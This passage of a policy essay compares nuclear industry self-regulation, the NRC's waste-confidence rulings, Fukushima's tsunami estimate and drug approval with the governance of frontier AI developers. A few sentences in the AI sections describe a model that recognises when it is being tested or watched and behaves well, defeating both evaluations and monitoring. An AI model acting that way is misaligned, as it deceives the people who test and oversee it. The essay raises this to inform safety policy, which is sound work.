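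President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979 that after years without harm to the public, the belief that nuclear plants were safe enough had grown into a conviction. Dewar warned of this when he wrote that success makes people forget the assumptions behind it. The commission wanted the industry and its regulator to assume instead that nuclear power was "by its very nature potentially dangerous" and to keep asking whether their safeguards were good enough. It also criticized the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for being preoccupied with regulations, and told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence.

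### The industry's own inspectors

The power companies had a strong reason to comply. After the accident, the regulator stopped issuing operating licenses for most of a year and ordered expensive changes at plants across the country, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. In December 1979 the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. INPO is a self-regulatory body, which means the industry pays for it to set safety standards for its members and check that they meet them.

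INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The inspectors, some of them on loan from other plants, spend about two weeks observing how operators respond to alarms and how carefully mechanics follow instructions, as well as checking whether the plant meets legal requirements. INPO then rates the plant from 1 to 5. It also collects reports of mishaps and circulates the lessons, so that operators in Pennsylvania learn about a stuck valve in Ohio.

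INPO does not publish its ratings, which encourages staff to be frank about their mistakes but prevents people who live near a plant from finding out how it scored. "Hostages of Each Other" (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how the system works. The title refers to the industry's realization that an accident at any plant could ruin every company in it. INPO's president discussed the ratings at a yearly meeting of the companies' chief executives, so an executive whose plant did badly had to sit among people whose businesses he was endangering.

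Low ratings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also cost companies money. Their mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, requires members to belong to INPO and considers its ratings when setting premiums.

By Rees's account, INPO spent years urging Philadelphia Electric, with little success, to improve how it ran Peach Bottom, one of the two plants that Rasmussen's team had used as a model. On March 31, 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping and playing video games on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that their recovery plan was inadequate and that the plant had embarrassed the whole industry. The company's two top executives soon left, and the plant did not restart until 1989.

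INPO knew about the trouble at Peach Bottom but could not end it alone. The regulator could close the plant but had no say over who ran the company. Together they got a result that neither had achieved separately. INPO's warnings carried more weight afterward because executives had seen what could happen if they ignored them.

American plants became much more reliable in the decades after 1979, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but so do tougher regulation and the closing of weak plants, and nobody can separate these effects neatly. INPO and the regulator also both missed the damage at Davis-Besse, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

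### A program without sanctions

The American chemical industry faced a similar crisis after December 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the accident damaged the reputation of chemical makers everywhere. In 1988 the industry's US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a program that required members to follow codes on safety, pollution and dealing with neighbors.

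"Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of the program from 1987 to 1996. Members improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join, which suggests that some wanted the reputation more than the discipline. King and Lenox found no sign that the program was working as promised, but because they could not assign companies to it at random, they could not prove that membership made anyone worse.

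In those years members assessed themselves, and the association had not expelled anyone for ignoring the codes. A company could therefore benefit from the program's reputation without paying for better equipment. INPO's members could not do this for long, because inspectors checked their plants, the insurer charged for poor ratings, and the regulator could stop them from selling electricity.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program would have been harder to run than INPO even with inspectors and penalties. A few dozen power companies ran nuclear plants, mostly as monopolies in separate territories, so they could give each other advice without losing customers. There were many more chemical companies, which made different products and often competed.

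### What AI developers have instead

Frontier AI developers also depend on each other's conduct. Anthropic warned investors that an accident at a rival could bring a public backlash. The developers' nearest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes guidance on testing and safeguards and helps fund safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses and dangerous capabilities.

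Sharing such information could prevent a repeat of what happened between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. But neither the forum's founding plan nor the 2025 agreement gave it the powers that made INPO effective:

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier Model Forum, under its founding plan and 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Teams visit each plant about every two years | Members assess themselves | None |
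| Ratings | Secret from the public, but known to other chief executives | None | None |
| Cost of doing badly | Higher premiums, pressure from other executives, and possible closure by the regulator | Expulsion, which the association had not used | None |

The forum resembles Responsible Care more than INPO on these points. Its members could give it inspectors, but INPO's practice of borrowing staff from other plants would be hard to copy. The members compete much more directly than the power companies did, and a visitor from a rival might learn things worth billions of dollars. Independent inspectors would be easier to accept, though someone would still have to ensure that a bad report had consequences for the company.

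AI developers also have no equivalent of the 1975 study. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published by Collman, Rogero and Brewer in April 2025, examined five developers' safety frameworks and found that none provided for estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Several developers have revised their frameworks since then. The paper called for developers to publish estimates, even rough ones, so that others could criticize them, as the Lewis group criticized Rasmussen's.

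There is a good case for this, but the arithmetic would be much less reliable for AI. Engineers knew how often pumps failed, while nobody has comparable records for the ways an AI system might escape control. Failures with a shared cause are also a worse problem for AI. A developer may rely on tests to detect a dangerous model and on monitoring to limit the damage if the tests miss it. If the model can recognize when people are watching, it may defeat both, and multiplying their failure rates would make the system look far safer than it is.

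Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Catastrophic Liability* that copying the Price-Anderson liability cap could encourage AI developers to adopt rigorous safety standards certified by a federal body. They acknowledge that a cap does not limit the harm itself. The history of Price-Anderson offers some support for such a bargain. Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive, added provisions that made the safety advisers' reports public and required a hearing on each reactor. The AEC disliked both provisions but accepted them to get the cap. Legislators could ask AI developers for at least as much in return for similar protection, and they would have more bargaining power before granting it than afterward.

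Hatz found that researchers were fairly optimistic about adapting nuclear safety rules to AI within a single country, but they also identified differences that limit the comparison. Software is harder to monitor than a reactor and changes faster. People also disagree about the dangers of AI much more than they disagreed about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. That disagreement could weaken an AI version of INPO, because executives who don't believe a rival's model could cause a catastrophe have little reason to confront that rival. Because AI changes so quickly, inspectors who returned to a developer after two years would find different models and probably different safeguards. They would need to be there continuously, with access to models before their release.

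## Nuclear waste: reactor licenses that rested on a promised future solution

Used reactor fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and the United States has never had a permanent place to put it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed reactors anyway because it expected a disposal site to be ready by the time one was needed. The industry's permission to operate therefore depended on a promise of future disposal.

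Fuel rods wear out after four to six years in a reactor. They come out hot and so radioactive that standing beside them could kill a person within minutes. Workers cool them in a deep pool of water at the plant for some years, and can then move them into dry casks, large containers of concrete and steel. Experts agree that the fuel should end up in a repository, a mine deep in stable rock.

Judge Harold Leventhal explained in *State of Minnesota v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a 1979 federal appeals case in the D.C. Circuit, that plant owners had expected to keep fuel in the pools only until it was cool enough to ship to a disposal site or to a reprocessing plant, which would extract the usable uranium and plutonium. But there was no disposal site, and in 1977 President Carter suspended commercial reprocessing because other countries might use the plutonium for bombs. The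 pools were filling up. Vermont Yankee's pool had room for 600 bundles of fuel rods, and without more space the plant would have had to close in August 1978. Its owner asked to fit 2,000 bundles by moving the pool's racks closer together, and the owner of the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota made a similar request.

### "Reasonable confidence"

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to stop licensing reactors until it could make a definite finding that safe waste disposal was possible. The commission refused in 1977 but added that it "would not continue to license reactors if it did not have reasonable confidence" in eventual safe disposal, as its *Waste Confidence Decision Update* (2010) recounts. Regulators and companies seldom say so plainly which claim their decisions depend on.

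When Minnesota and a New England group objected to the crowded pools, the appeal board treated the commission's statement of confidence as settled policy and presumed that repositories would be available when needed. The commission had not held a hearing on the evidence for that statement, and one commissioner, Peter Bradford, protested this.

The appeals court ruled in May 1979, eight weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island. It agreed that the commission could answer the question once for all plants, and that the answer could only be a prediction. But it sent the matter back, asking the commission to determine whether there was reasonable assurance of somewhere else to put the fuel by the time the two plants' licenses expired, between 2007 and 2009, and if not, whether the fuel could stay safely at the plants.

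The court left in place the plants' permission to store more spent fuel in their pools, because canceling it would have shut the plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told a correspondent that it believed the court had not intended to halt licensing either. A judge who doubts the promise behind a license has to weigh those doubts against the consequences of closing a plant that already supplies electricity.

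### From a date to "when necessary"

In the proceeding that followed, the utilities told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that there was "no technical reason" why an off-site facility could not be running by 1995. The Natural Resources Defense Council answered that the commission needed "a basis in fact" for its confidence, and that nobody yet had a working disposal plan. Congress then passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which set a schedule for a repository and provided money for it. The industry argued that the law was good reason for confidence, but public interest groups thought it was too ambiguous.

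The commission sided with the industry. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Waste Confidence Decision* (1984), it found reasonable assurance of at least one repository by 2007 to 2009, the years that the court had asked about. It called this finding "unavoidably in the nature of a prediction" and undertook to review it at least every five years. The wording then changed as follows:

| Year | When the commission expected a repository | How long it thought fuel could safely stay in storage after a reactor's license ended |
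|---|---|---|
| 1977 | When needed | No finding |
| 1984 | 2007 to 2009 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | First quarter of the 21st century | At least 30 years |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |

The first date slipped because Congress had told the Department of Energy in 1987 to study only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the department would have to start again elsewhere if that site proved unsuitable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1990) also said that naming a single year would "misleadingly imply a degree of precision now unattainable," and it began reviewing its forecast every ten years instead of every five. The Commission was being honest about its uncertainty, but these changes gave outsiders fewer chances to show that its forecast was wrong.

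Even the looser date gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a stake in approving Yucca Mountain. The commission would have to judge whether the site was safe, and rejecting the only candidate would almost certainly make its own forecast wrong. Nevada made this argument in a 2005 petition, which the commission denied.

The Department of Energy applied for a license for Yucca Mountain in 2008, then moved to withdraw the application in 2010 under President Obama. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was then revising its forecast of when a repository would be available, because companies had applied to build new reactors and it wanted to settle the waste question. It assumed that Yucca Mountain would never open. It still thought the government could build a repository within 25 to 35 years of deciding to, but it could not predict when the political obstacles would end. So it dropped the date and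 promised a repository "when necessary," meaning before storage became unsafe.

Critics could not refute that version by pointing to a missed deadline. They could prove it false only if storage became unsafe before a repository existed, and by then the proof would be of little use.

### What if nobody ever builds a repository?

New York, three other states, the Prairie Island Indian Community and several environmental groups sued, and they won in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 2012). The court decided the case under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of their major actions.

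The commission argued that its finding did not license any reactor and so was not a major action. The court disagreed, because the finding settled the waste question for every future license and opponents of a particular plant could not reopen it at that plant's hearing.

The commission therefore had to consider both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be. It could ignore the severity only if the harm was so unlikely as to be "remote and speculative." Reasonable assurance of success is a much weaker standard. Someone who is 90 percent sure of finding a repository site may fairly claim reasonable assurance, but a one-in-ten chance of keeping the waste at the plants forever is not remote. The commission had never studied what would happen if no repository was built, and the court wrote that it "apparently has no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository." The commission's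 existing table of the environmental effects of nuclear fuel did not cover that case, because it was based on the assumption that there would be a repository.

The judges said they shared the challengers' "considerable skepticism" about whether the government could build a permanent waste repository, but they did not need to decide that question. Even if the commission's forecast was reasonable, it would have lost because it had not examined the consequences of being wrong.

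The court found similar gaps in the claim that fuel could stay in the pools for 60 years after a license ended. The commission had argued that past leaks did negligible harm in the near term. The court replied that this may have been luck and was little evidence about leaks over another 30 years. The commission had also cited its inspections, but the court thought this amounted to saying that leaks would not happen because the regulator was "on duty." The commission had estimated the likelihood of fires in the pools without examining their consequences.

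### The pause and the new rule

On August 7, 2012, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said in an order that it would not issue any license that depended on the rejected finding until it had dealt with the court's objections (*In the Matter of Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Project, LLC*). The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *NRC Halts Nuclear Reactor Licensing Decisions* (2012) counted at least 19 final decisions on hold, including nine on licenses to build and run new reactors and eight on renewals.

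The pause did the industry little damage. New permissions depended on the claim, but the industry could operate for two years without them. Staff went on reviewing applications, and Power Magazine reported that no license decisions were imminent. Existing plants kept running. One reactor at Indian Point, north of New York City, passed the end of its 40-year license in 2013 and stayed open, because federal rules let a plant operate while the regulator considers a renewal request filed on time.

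The commission used the two years to write a replacement, *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2014). This time it examined storage for 60 years after a reactor's license ends, for another 100 years, and indefinitely. It also stopped calling the subject "waste confidence," as almost everyone who commented had wanted, according to *NRC Approves Final Rule on Spent Fuel Storage* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2014). The Limerick plant in Pennsylvania received a 20-year extension the week the rule took effect, according to *NRC Rule for Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel Takes Effect* (Dillon, 2014). Opponents sued again, and the D.C. Circuit (2016) observed that the country still "lacks a permanent solution" but upheld the rule.

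Reactor licenses now depend on a claim that storage is tolerable for as long as it lasts, rather than on a forecast that somebody will build a repository. This claim is easier to check today, but it relies on somebody remembering to replace the storage casks, and paying for it, long after the companies that sold the electricity have gone. In the proposed version of the rule, the commission assumed that plant owners could replace the dry casks every 100 years, according to Power Magazine.

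The first quarter of the century ended in 2025, and in 2026 the United States still has no repository for this fuel. The Committee to Bridge the Gap's *50 Years of Power* (2026) says that events have "repeatedly" disproven the commission's confidence. The advocacy group is right about the dates, but the commission's confidence in the engineering is easier to defend, since Finland approved construction of a repository in 2015 and the US government has buried some military waste in a New Mexico salt bed since 1999. Finding a place whose residents and politicians will accept the fuel has been harder. Taxpayers have paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages because the Department of Energy did not start collecting the fuel in 1998, as its contracts required.

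### California asked for a demonstration first

In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that a demonstrated, federally approved means of permanent waste disposal existed. Federal regulators, by contrast, allowed reactors as long as they expected a solution.

Two power companies challenged the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983 on economic grounds. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of reactors, so a state could not ban them as unsafe. But states may decide what kinds of power plant they need and can afford, so a state could judge a plant a bad investment even if the federal government had licensed it as safe. California argued that, without a disposal site, storing the waste could become unpredictably expensive or force reactors to shut down, as had nearly happened at Vermont Yankee. The Court accepted this explanation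 and declined to search for a hidden safety motive.

It is hard to tell how much difference the law made, because American utilities ordered almost no reactors anywhere in the following decades. California's rule was better protection against a broken promise, but relying on the federal promise probably left the country healthier, even though that promise failed. If the federal government had applied California's rule from the start, it would never have licensed a commercial reactor, and utilities would probably have burned more coal, which has killed many people through air pollution. Nobody is known to have died from radiation from fuel stored at an American power plant.

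### Could an AI developer afford to wait?

A developer that expects alignment to keep pace with capability is also asking for permission before it has a solution. It builds stronger models now and counts on researchers to learn how to control them before they become too dangerous. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was closer to California's approach, since the company made further training conditional on more safeguards.

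Spent fuel is a by-product, so a power company can leave it in a cask and go on selling electricity. Waiting for a repository costs the company relatively little. An AI developer can also put a dangerous model in storage, where it will do no harm unless someone steals it, but the model is the product the developer wants to sell. Waiting is therefore much more expensive for the developer, which will be under more pressure to decide that the problem is solved.

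Alignment may also be a harder problem than nuclear waste disposal. The commission said in 1990 that a repository required no major technological breakthrough, and it still got the date wrong. Alignment researchers cannot be nearly as sure that existing methods will work on much more capable systems. Their task changes as models improve, whereas fuel that leaves a reactor today is not much harder to bury than fuel from 1976.

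Everyone could see in 2009 that there was no waste repository. An AI developer, by contrast, might wrongly believe it had solved alignment because its model recognized when it was being tested and behaved well, and discover the mistake only after giving the model extensive access and responsibility.

The waste promise was also official, which made it harder to contest at a license hearing. But a public agency had to give reasons for it, and states could sue the agency when the reasons were poor. No American agency licenses frontier models, so there is no official finding about future alignment to challenge. A developer's own forecast can stay vague as long as its customers and investors tolerate it.

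Regulators could still ask, as the court did in 1979, whether we can safely stay where we are if the solution is late. To answer, a developer would have to name the capabilities beyond which it does not trust its present methods, and say what it would do if it reached them with nothing better. It might promise, for example, to sell only its existing models for three years. It would then need to show that those models were safe enough to keep running, that thieves could not take any stronger models it held back, and that it could still pay its bills. Paying its bills would be difficult for Anthropic, given its cloud computing commitments. The fallback would also have to apply to the developer's rivals, as the 2012 pause applied to every applicant for a reactor license.

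Anthropic has already written part of such an answer. It argues that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the damage from severe misalignment it has overlooked. By the reasoning of the 2012 ruling, that leaves a large enough chance of failure that Anthropic would also have to describe how bad the damage could be if the safeguards failed, and explain why that risk was acceptable.

A fallback can reduce the pressure to find a real solution. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission once described storing spent fuel as an interim measure, but since 2014 it has been able to license reactors whether or not anyone is working on a repository. If regulators accepted a developer's claim that it could contain misaligned models indefinitely, the developer would have less reason to fix them. That would be worse than the arrangement for nuclear waste, because spent fuel becomes less radioactive over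 time, while developers would be trying to contain more capable models every year.

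## Fukushima and the tsunami estimate of 2008

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's northeast coast. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 meters, far more than the plant could withstand. The company asked for more research and left the plant as it was. On March 11, 2011, a wave of about that height flooded the site, and three reactor cores melted. TEPCO later admitted it had been slow to improve its plants partly because it feared improvements would make people think the plants were unsafe.

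### The safety myth

American regulators claimed that a severe reactor accident was very unlikely, but Japanese power companies and officials told the towns around their plants that one would not happen. Critics called this assurance the "safety myth". Suzuki (2026) argues in *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* that it gave people a "small peace of mind" but sacrificed the nation's "great safety".

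The power companies needed nearby towns to believe their reactors were safe. Japanese law did not let a governor or mayor close a reactor, but by custom a company sought local consent before restarting one after serious trouble.

Plant owners also needed the courts to believe their safety claims, because residents could sue to stop a plant. In a 2007 case about the Hamaoka plant, the nuclear engineer Haruki Madarame testified for the owner that designers need not assume two emergency generators would fail at once. He argued that they could never build anything if they allowed for every such possibility. The owner won. Madarame was right that designers must leave some possibilities out, but a single flood can easily disable two generators in its path. By 2011 he chaired the government's Nuclear Safety Commission.

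### The falsified records of 2002

In August 2002 Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, announced that TEPCO appeared to have falsified inspection records in 29 cases, many involving cracks in reactor parts. An inspector who had worked for General Electric had alerted the government two years earlier. TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks.

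Most of the cracks were probably not dangerous. But Japan had no standard for how large a crack was acceptable in a working reactor, and in practice the rules required parts to stay as good as new. An engineer who reported a harmless crack could therefore cause a long and expensive shutdown. Japan adopted a standard for judging cracks in 2003 and increased the penalties for false records.

This gave companies less reason to hide wear in old parts, but did not make it easier for them to admit that a plant's original design was inadequate. In 2002 TEPCO also finished a set of measures for severe accidents, including vents for the containment vessels and power connections between neighboring reactors. It took no further measures of that kind before 2011, according to TEPCO (2012).

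### From 3.1 meters to 15.7 meters

TEPCO designed Fukushima Daiichi for a tsunami of 3.1 meters, the height a wave from Chile reached in 1960. In 2002 it raised the figure to 5.7 meters, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The employee who assessed the tsunami danger thought this left a comfortable margin, since it was nearly double the highest wave on record. The equipment staff accepted the number without checking it. TEPCO also found that this employee had not realized that a wave higher than the site would lead directly to a severe accident. The main buildings of the first four reactors stood 10 meters above the sea.

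Japan's tsunami records covered only a few centuries, and geological evidence reached back about a thousand years. If a giant wave strikes a coast once in 1,000 years on average, 400 years of records have a two-in-three chance of not including one.

In July 2002 a government panel of earthquake scientists warned that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the Japan Trench, the deep fault off the northeast coast. That included the stretch off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. The panel put the chance for any given stretch at about 6 percent in 30 years, or roughly one in 500 each year. Engineers normally want the risk of a core meltdown to be far lower.

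TEPCO tested the panel's warning in 2008. Its consultants took a model of the 1896 earthquake, which had caused a deadly tsunami on the coast farther north, and applied it to the sea off Fukushima. They calculated that a tsunami would reach 15.7 meters at the southern end of the site.

Engineers took the result to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, in June. They estimated that a seawall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. On July 31 Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question and to keep using the older method until it answered. TEPCO did not give the regulator the 15.7-meter figure until March 7, 2011.

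Further study was a reasonable response to a surprising result, but the society's work would take years, and TEPCO did little to protect the plant in the meantime. Much of the emergency power equipment was in basements. Watertight doors or a spare generator uphill would have cost much less than a seawall and would also have helped against smaller floods. TEPCO had also not acted on an earlier warning from 1999, when flooding at the Le Blayais plant in France contributed to a loss of outside power.

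### March 11, 2011

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant's outside power. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and the emergency generators started. The largest wave arrived about 50 minutes later. The government's Investigation Committee put its height at more than 15 meters. The water disabled much of the equipment that distributed power and all but one of the plant's emergency generators.

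Without power, the operators could not keep the fuel cool, and three cores melted over the next few days. Hydrogen explosions wrecked the reactor buildings. More than 150,000 people left their homes.

In its 1966 application to build the plant, TEPCO told the government that duplicate safety equipment would shut down and cool a reactor in an accident. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) acknowledges that the designers paid too little attention to earthquakes and tsunamis that could disable all of this equipment at once.

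### Why TEPCO feared its own improvements

TEPCO published an internal investigation in June 2012, and critics called it self-justification from beginning to end. The company then set up a task force under outside supervision. That October the task force concluded that TEPCO could have acted on the earlier tsunami assessments, which DW described as a turnaround from the company's claim that it could not have prepared. It also listed what had worried people at TEPCO:

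- If the company disclosed its tsunami studies, it might have to shut the plant immediately.
- If it admitted that it needed more measures against severe accidents, opponents could use the admission in court.
- New equipment might alarm nearby residents and "add momentum to anti-nuclear movements."
- Officials might order a plant to stay shut until the new measures were ready.

These fears follow from the claim of absolute safety. If a resident sees a new wall going up and asks whether the plant was unsafe before, a company that made this claim has no good answer, while one that had admitted a small risk could reply that the wall reduces it.

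The safety claim can make a cheap repair expensive. Suppose a watertight door costs 100 million yen, and a manager thinks there is a one in ten chance that installing it will lead to a shutdown costing 100 billion yen. The expected cost of the shutdown is 10 billion yen, a hundred times the price of the door. TEPCO's managers knew how much a shutdown could cost, because an earthquake in 2007 had stopped all seven reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the company's largest plant, and pushed TEPCO into a loss.

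The task force did not show that these fears decided the July 2008 meeting. Fear of a shutdown was one of five underlying causes it gave for the tsunami failures. The others included excessive paperwork and departments that did not share information. Blaming company culture also spread responsibility, which was convenient while individual executives faced legal action. Still, TEPCO had little reason to invent a motive that made it look worse. Its 2013 plan added that staff had expected regulators and towns to respond to any newly announced risk with excessive demands.

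### Why fear a friendly regulator?

A commission set up by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that collusion between TEPCO, the regulators and the government had caused the accident. In passages that Suzuki quotes, the commission found "a typical example of 'regulatory capture,'" in which the industry controls the agency meant to supervise it. The power companies' federation had lobbied to weaken earthquake rules and to limit new requirements for severe accidents. The commission also criticized TEPCO's "manipulative management culture" (quoted in International House of Japan, 2026).

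This is consistent with TEPCO's account, because TEPCO had reason to fear a public admission even if it controlled its regulator and no official wanted one. The regulator had approved the existing reactors, so ordering a major improvement would cast doubt on its own approvals and help the people suing to overturn them. The commission found that companies and regulators both wanted to avoid shutdowns and lawsuits, and repeatedly avoided or postponed anything that might cause them.

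The government's own investigators were more charitable to the people involved. They concluded that the companies and the government were "bound by a myth of nuclear safety" and had failed to see the danger as real, according to Rappler's *Japan, TEPCO ignored nuclear accident risks*. The two findings are compatible, because someone who hears for years that a severe accident cannot happen may sincerely distrust a calculation showing that it can, especially when accepting the result would be expensive.

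### Was the estimate good enough to act on?

TEPCO's executives had a serious defense. The government panel had expressed low confidence in its forecast of where such an earthquake might occur, and the civil engineers' established method did not place one off Fukushima. The 2011 earthquake also released more than ten times as much energy as the one in TEPCO's model. In the model, water came over mainly at the ends of the site, but the real wave came over the whole front, so a seawall built to match the model might not have stopped it.

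In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto and two other former executives of criminal negligence. It found that they had not had enough warning to justify shutting the plant until they had protected it. A higher court agreed in 2023, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro. The third defendant, Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died. Suzuki objects that such a ruling treats safety as homework, since it lets a company fulfill its duty by preparing for every hazard on the regulator's list, even if the list is missing one.

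The civil courts disagreed. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not owe damages to evacuees, because the defenses it could have ordered would probably not have prevented the accident. The next month, in a shareholder lawsuit, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen, then roughly $95 billion. The court found the earthquake forecast credible enough to require action and thought that waterproofing could have prevented the disaster. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed that judgment, finding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami.

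The evidence in 2008 may have been too weak to justify closing the plant, but it was strong enough to justify watertight doors. Another company had done similarly modest work at the Tokai Daini plant, farther south, raising the wall around the seawater pumps after the local prefecture published a new tsunami estimate. The work was unfinished in March 2011, but two of the three emergency generators kept running.

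### TEPCO after the accident

Japanese law exempts a nuclear operator from liability for an "abnormally large natural disaster." Officials considered applying this exemption to TEPCO, but they held the company responsible and created a public body to help it pay. The government took control of TEPCO in 2012.

All of Japan's reactors eventually shut down after the accident. By January 2026, 15 of the 33 that could still operate had restarted, according to The Straits Times' *Japan's TEPCO restarts world's biggest nuclear plant* (2026). The fifteenth was No. 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the first TEPCO reactor to restart since the disaster. The company stopped it two days later because of an alarm and started it again on February 9, according to The Japan News' *TEPCO's Niigata Pref. Nuclear Power Plant Begins Transmitting Power to Tokyo Area* (2026).

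A new regulator, founded in 2012, can make old reactors meet new standards. It requires a facility that could keep a reactor under control after a terrorist attack, but gives companies time to build it. In November 2026 TEPCO again delayed the facility for reactor No. 7, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Delays Antiterror Facility Completion at Niigata N-Plant*. Reactor No. 6 can run without one until April 2031. Such a deadline removes much of the fear that TEPCO described, because a company can admit that a plant needs an improvement without having to close it immediately.

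Dishonesty has continued under the new rules. In January 2026 the regulator suspended its review of Hamaoka because the plant's owner, Chubu Electric, had falsified earthquake data. Chubu's president, Kingo Hayashi, resigned as head of the power companies' federation and said that the business "cannot exist without public trust," according to CNA's *TEPCO delays restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear power plant*.

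### Could a safety threshold discourage repairs?

Unlike TEPCO, AI developers mostly avoid absolute safety claims, so they have room to make small revisions. A developer that calls a risk "very low" can add a safeguard and say the risk is now lower still. It can also admit to being somewhat less sure, as Anthropic did when it raised its misalignment rating, without having to stop selling its models.

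"Threshold not reached" is a riskier kind of statement because there are only two possible findings, and one of them can be expensive. If a developer's policy requires stronger security once a model crosses a threshold, managers have a reason to ask for another study when a test suggests the model has crossed it. They may also delay a safeguard that would look like an admission that it has. Nobody has shown that an AI developer has done this, although METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold that the company judged they had not reached.

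Anthropic avoided this trap at least once, when it applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model required them. Such precautions are also easier in software, because a developer can often add one without years of construction or a visible new wall. But if the developer makes the repair quietly, outsiders may never learn about the fault.

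Courts and regulators can make repairs less risky for the company that makes them. American federal courts generally do not let an injured person use a later repair as proof that a product was defective, partly because companies might otherwise leave dangerous products unrepaired. That rule does not protect a company from its customers' reactions, or cover repairs made before anyone is hurt. A regulator could also set deadlines, as Japan did, and let a developer keep running a model while it adds a safeguard. Japan's five years would be far too long for AI, however, and some dangers would justify stopping the model at once.

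Suzuki fears that Japan is creating a new safety myth, in which people assume a plant is safe because it met every requirement. The same could happen with AI thresholds, and developers write most of their own requirements. He would prefer regulators to set an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and let the company work out how to meet it. For an AI developer, the objective might be to limit the damage if a model turns out to be more capable than its tests suggested. The developer would then have a reason to strengthen its monitoring while experts were still arguing about the threshold.

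## Prescription drugs: Vioxx and OxyContin

A company may not sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted evidence that it is safe and effective. AI developers face no such rule, and people who want stricter control of AI often cite drug approval as the model. But the FDA approved the drugs behind two of the worst drug disasters of recent decades, largely on evidence from their manufacturers. Merck's painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks, and Purdue Pharma's OxyContin helped start an epidemic of opioid addiction.

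### How drugs came to need approval

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, without testing whether the mixture was toxic. No law required such a test. The product killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", a term for a medicine that contains alcohol, and it contained none.

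Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to send the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. But if the agency did not object within 60 days, or 180 if it took an extension, the company could sell the drug.

In September 1960 the American firm Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women in Europe took for nausea. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the evidence of safety thin. Whenever the deadline approached, she declared the application incomplete and asked for more data. Late in 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies. The drug harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, few of them American, although Richardson-Merrell had given more than two million tablets to over 1,000 doctors for what it called investigational use.

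Before 1962, a new drug could go on the market if the FDA's reviewer ran out of time to resolve doubts about it. Congress ended that approval by default, and a drug now stays off the market until the FDA consents. The company must show through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that the drug is effective as well as safe. It must also notify the agency before testing a new drug on people.

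The law left testing to the companies. Trials can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, most candidate drugs fail, and Congress has preferred that the firms hoping to profit bear the losses. In exchange, the FDA controls how companies report what they find. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) describes how a company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in support of an application, state beforehand how it will collect and analyze the data, and report the results by those methods. The company also hands over the raw data, and the FDA's own statisticians check the analysis, whereas the aviation regulator lets manufacturers' employees do part of its checking.

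These rules make it hard for a company to hide a bad result from the FDA, but they do less about trials that nobody runs. The company normally chooses the patients, the length of the trial and the treatment to compare with its drug, and Merck's choice of that treatment mattered a great deal.

### A heart attack rate with two explanations

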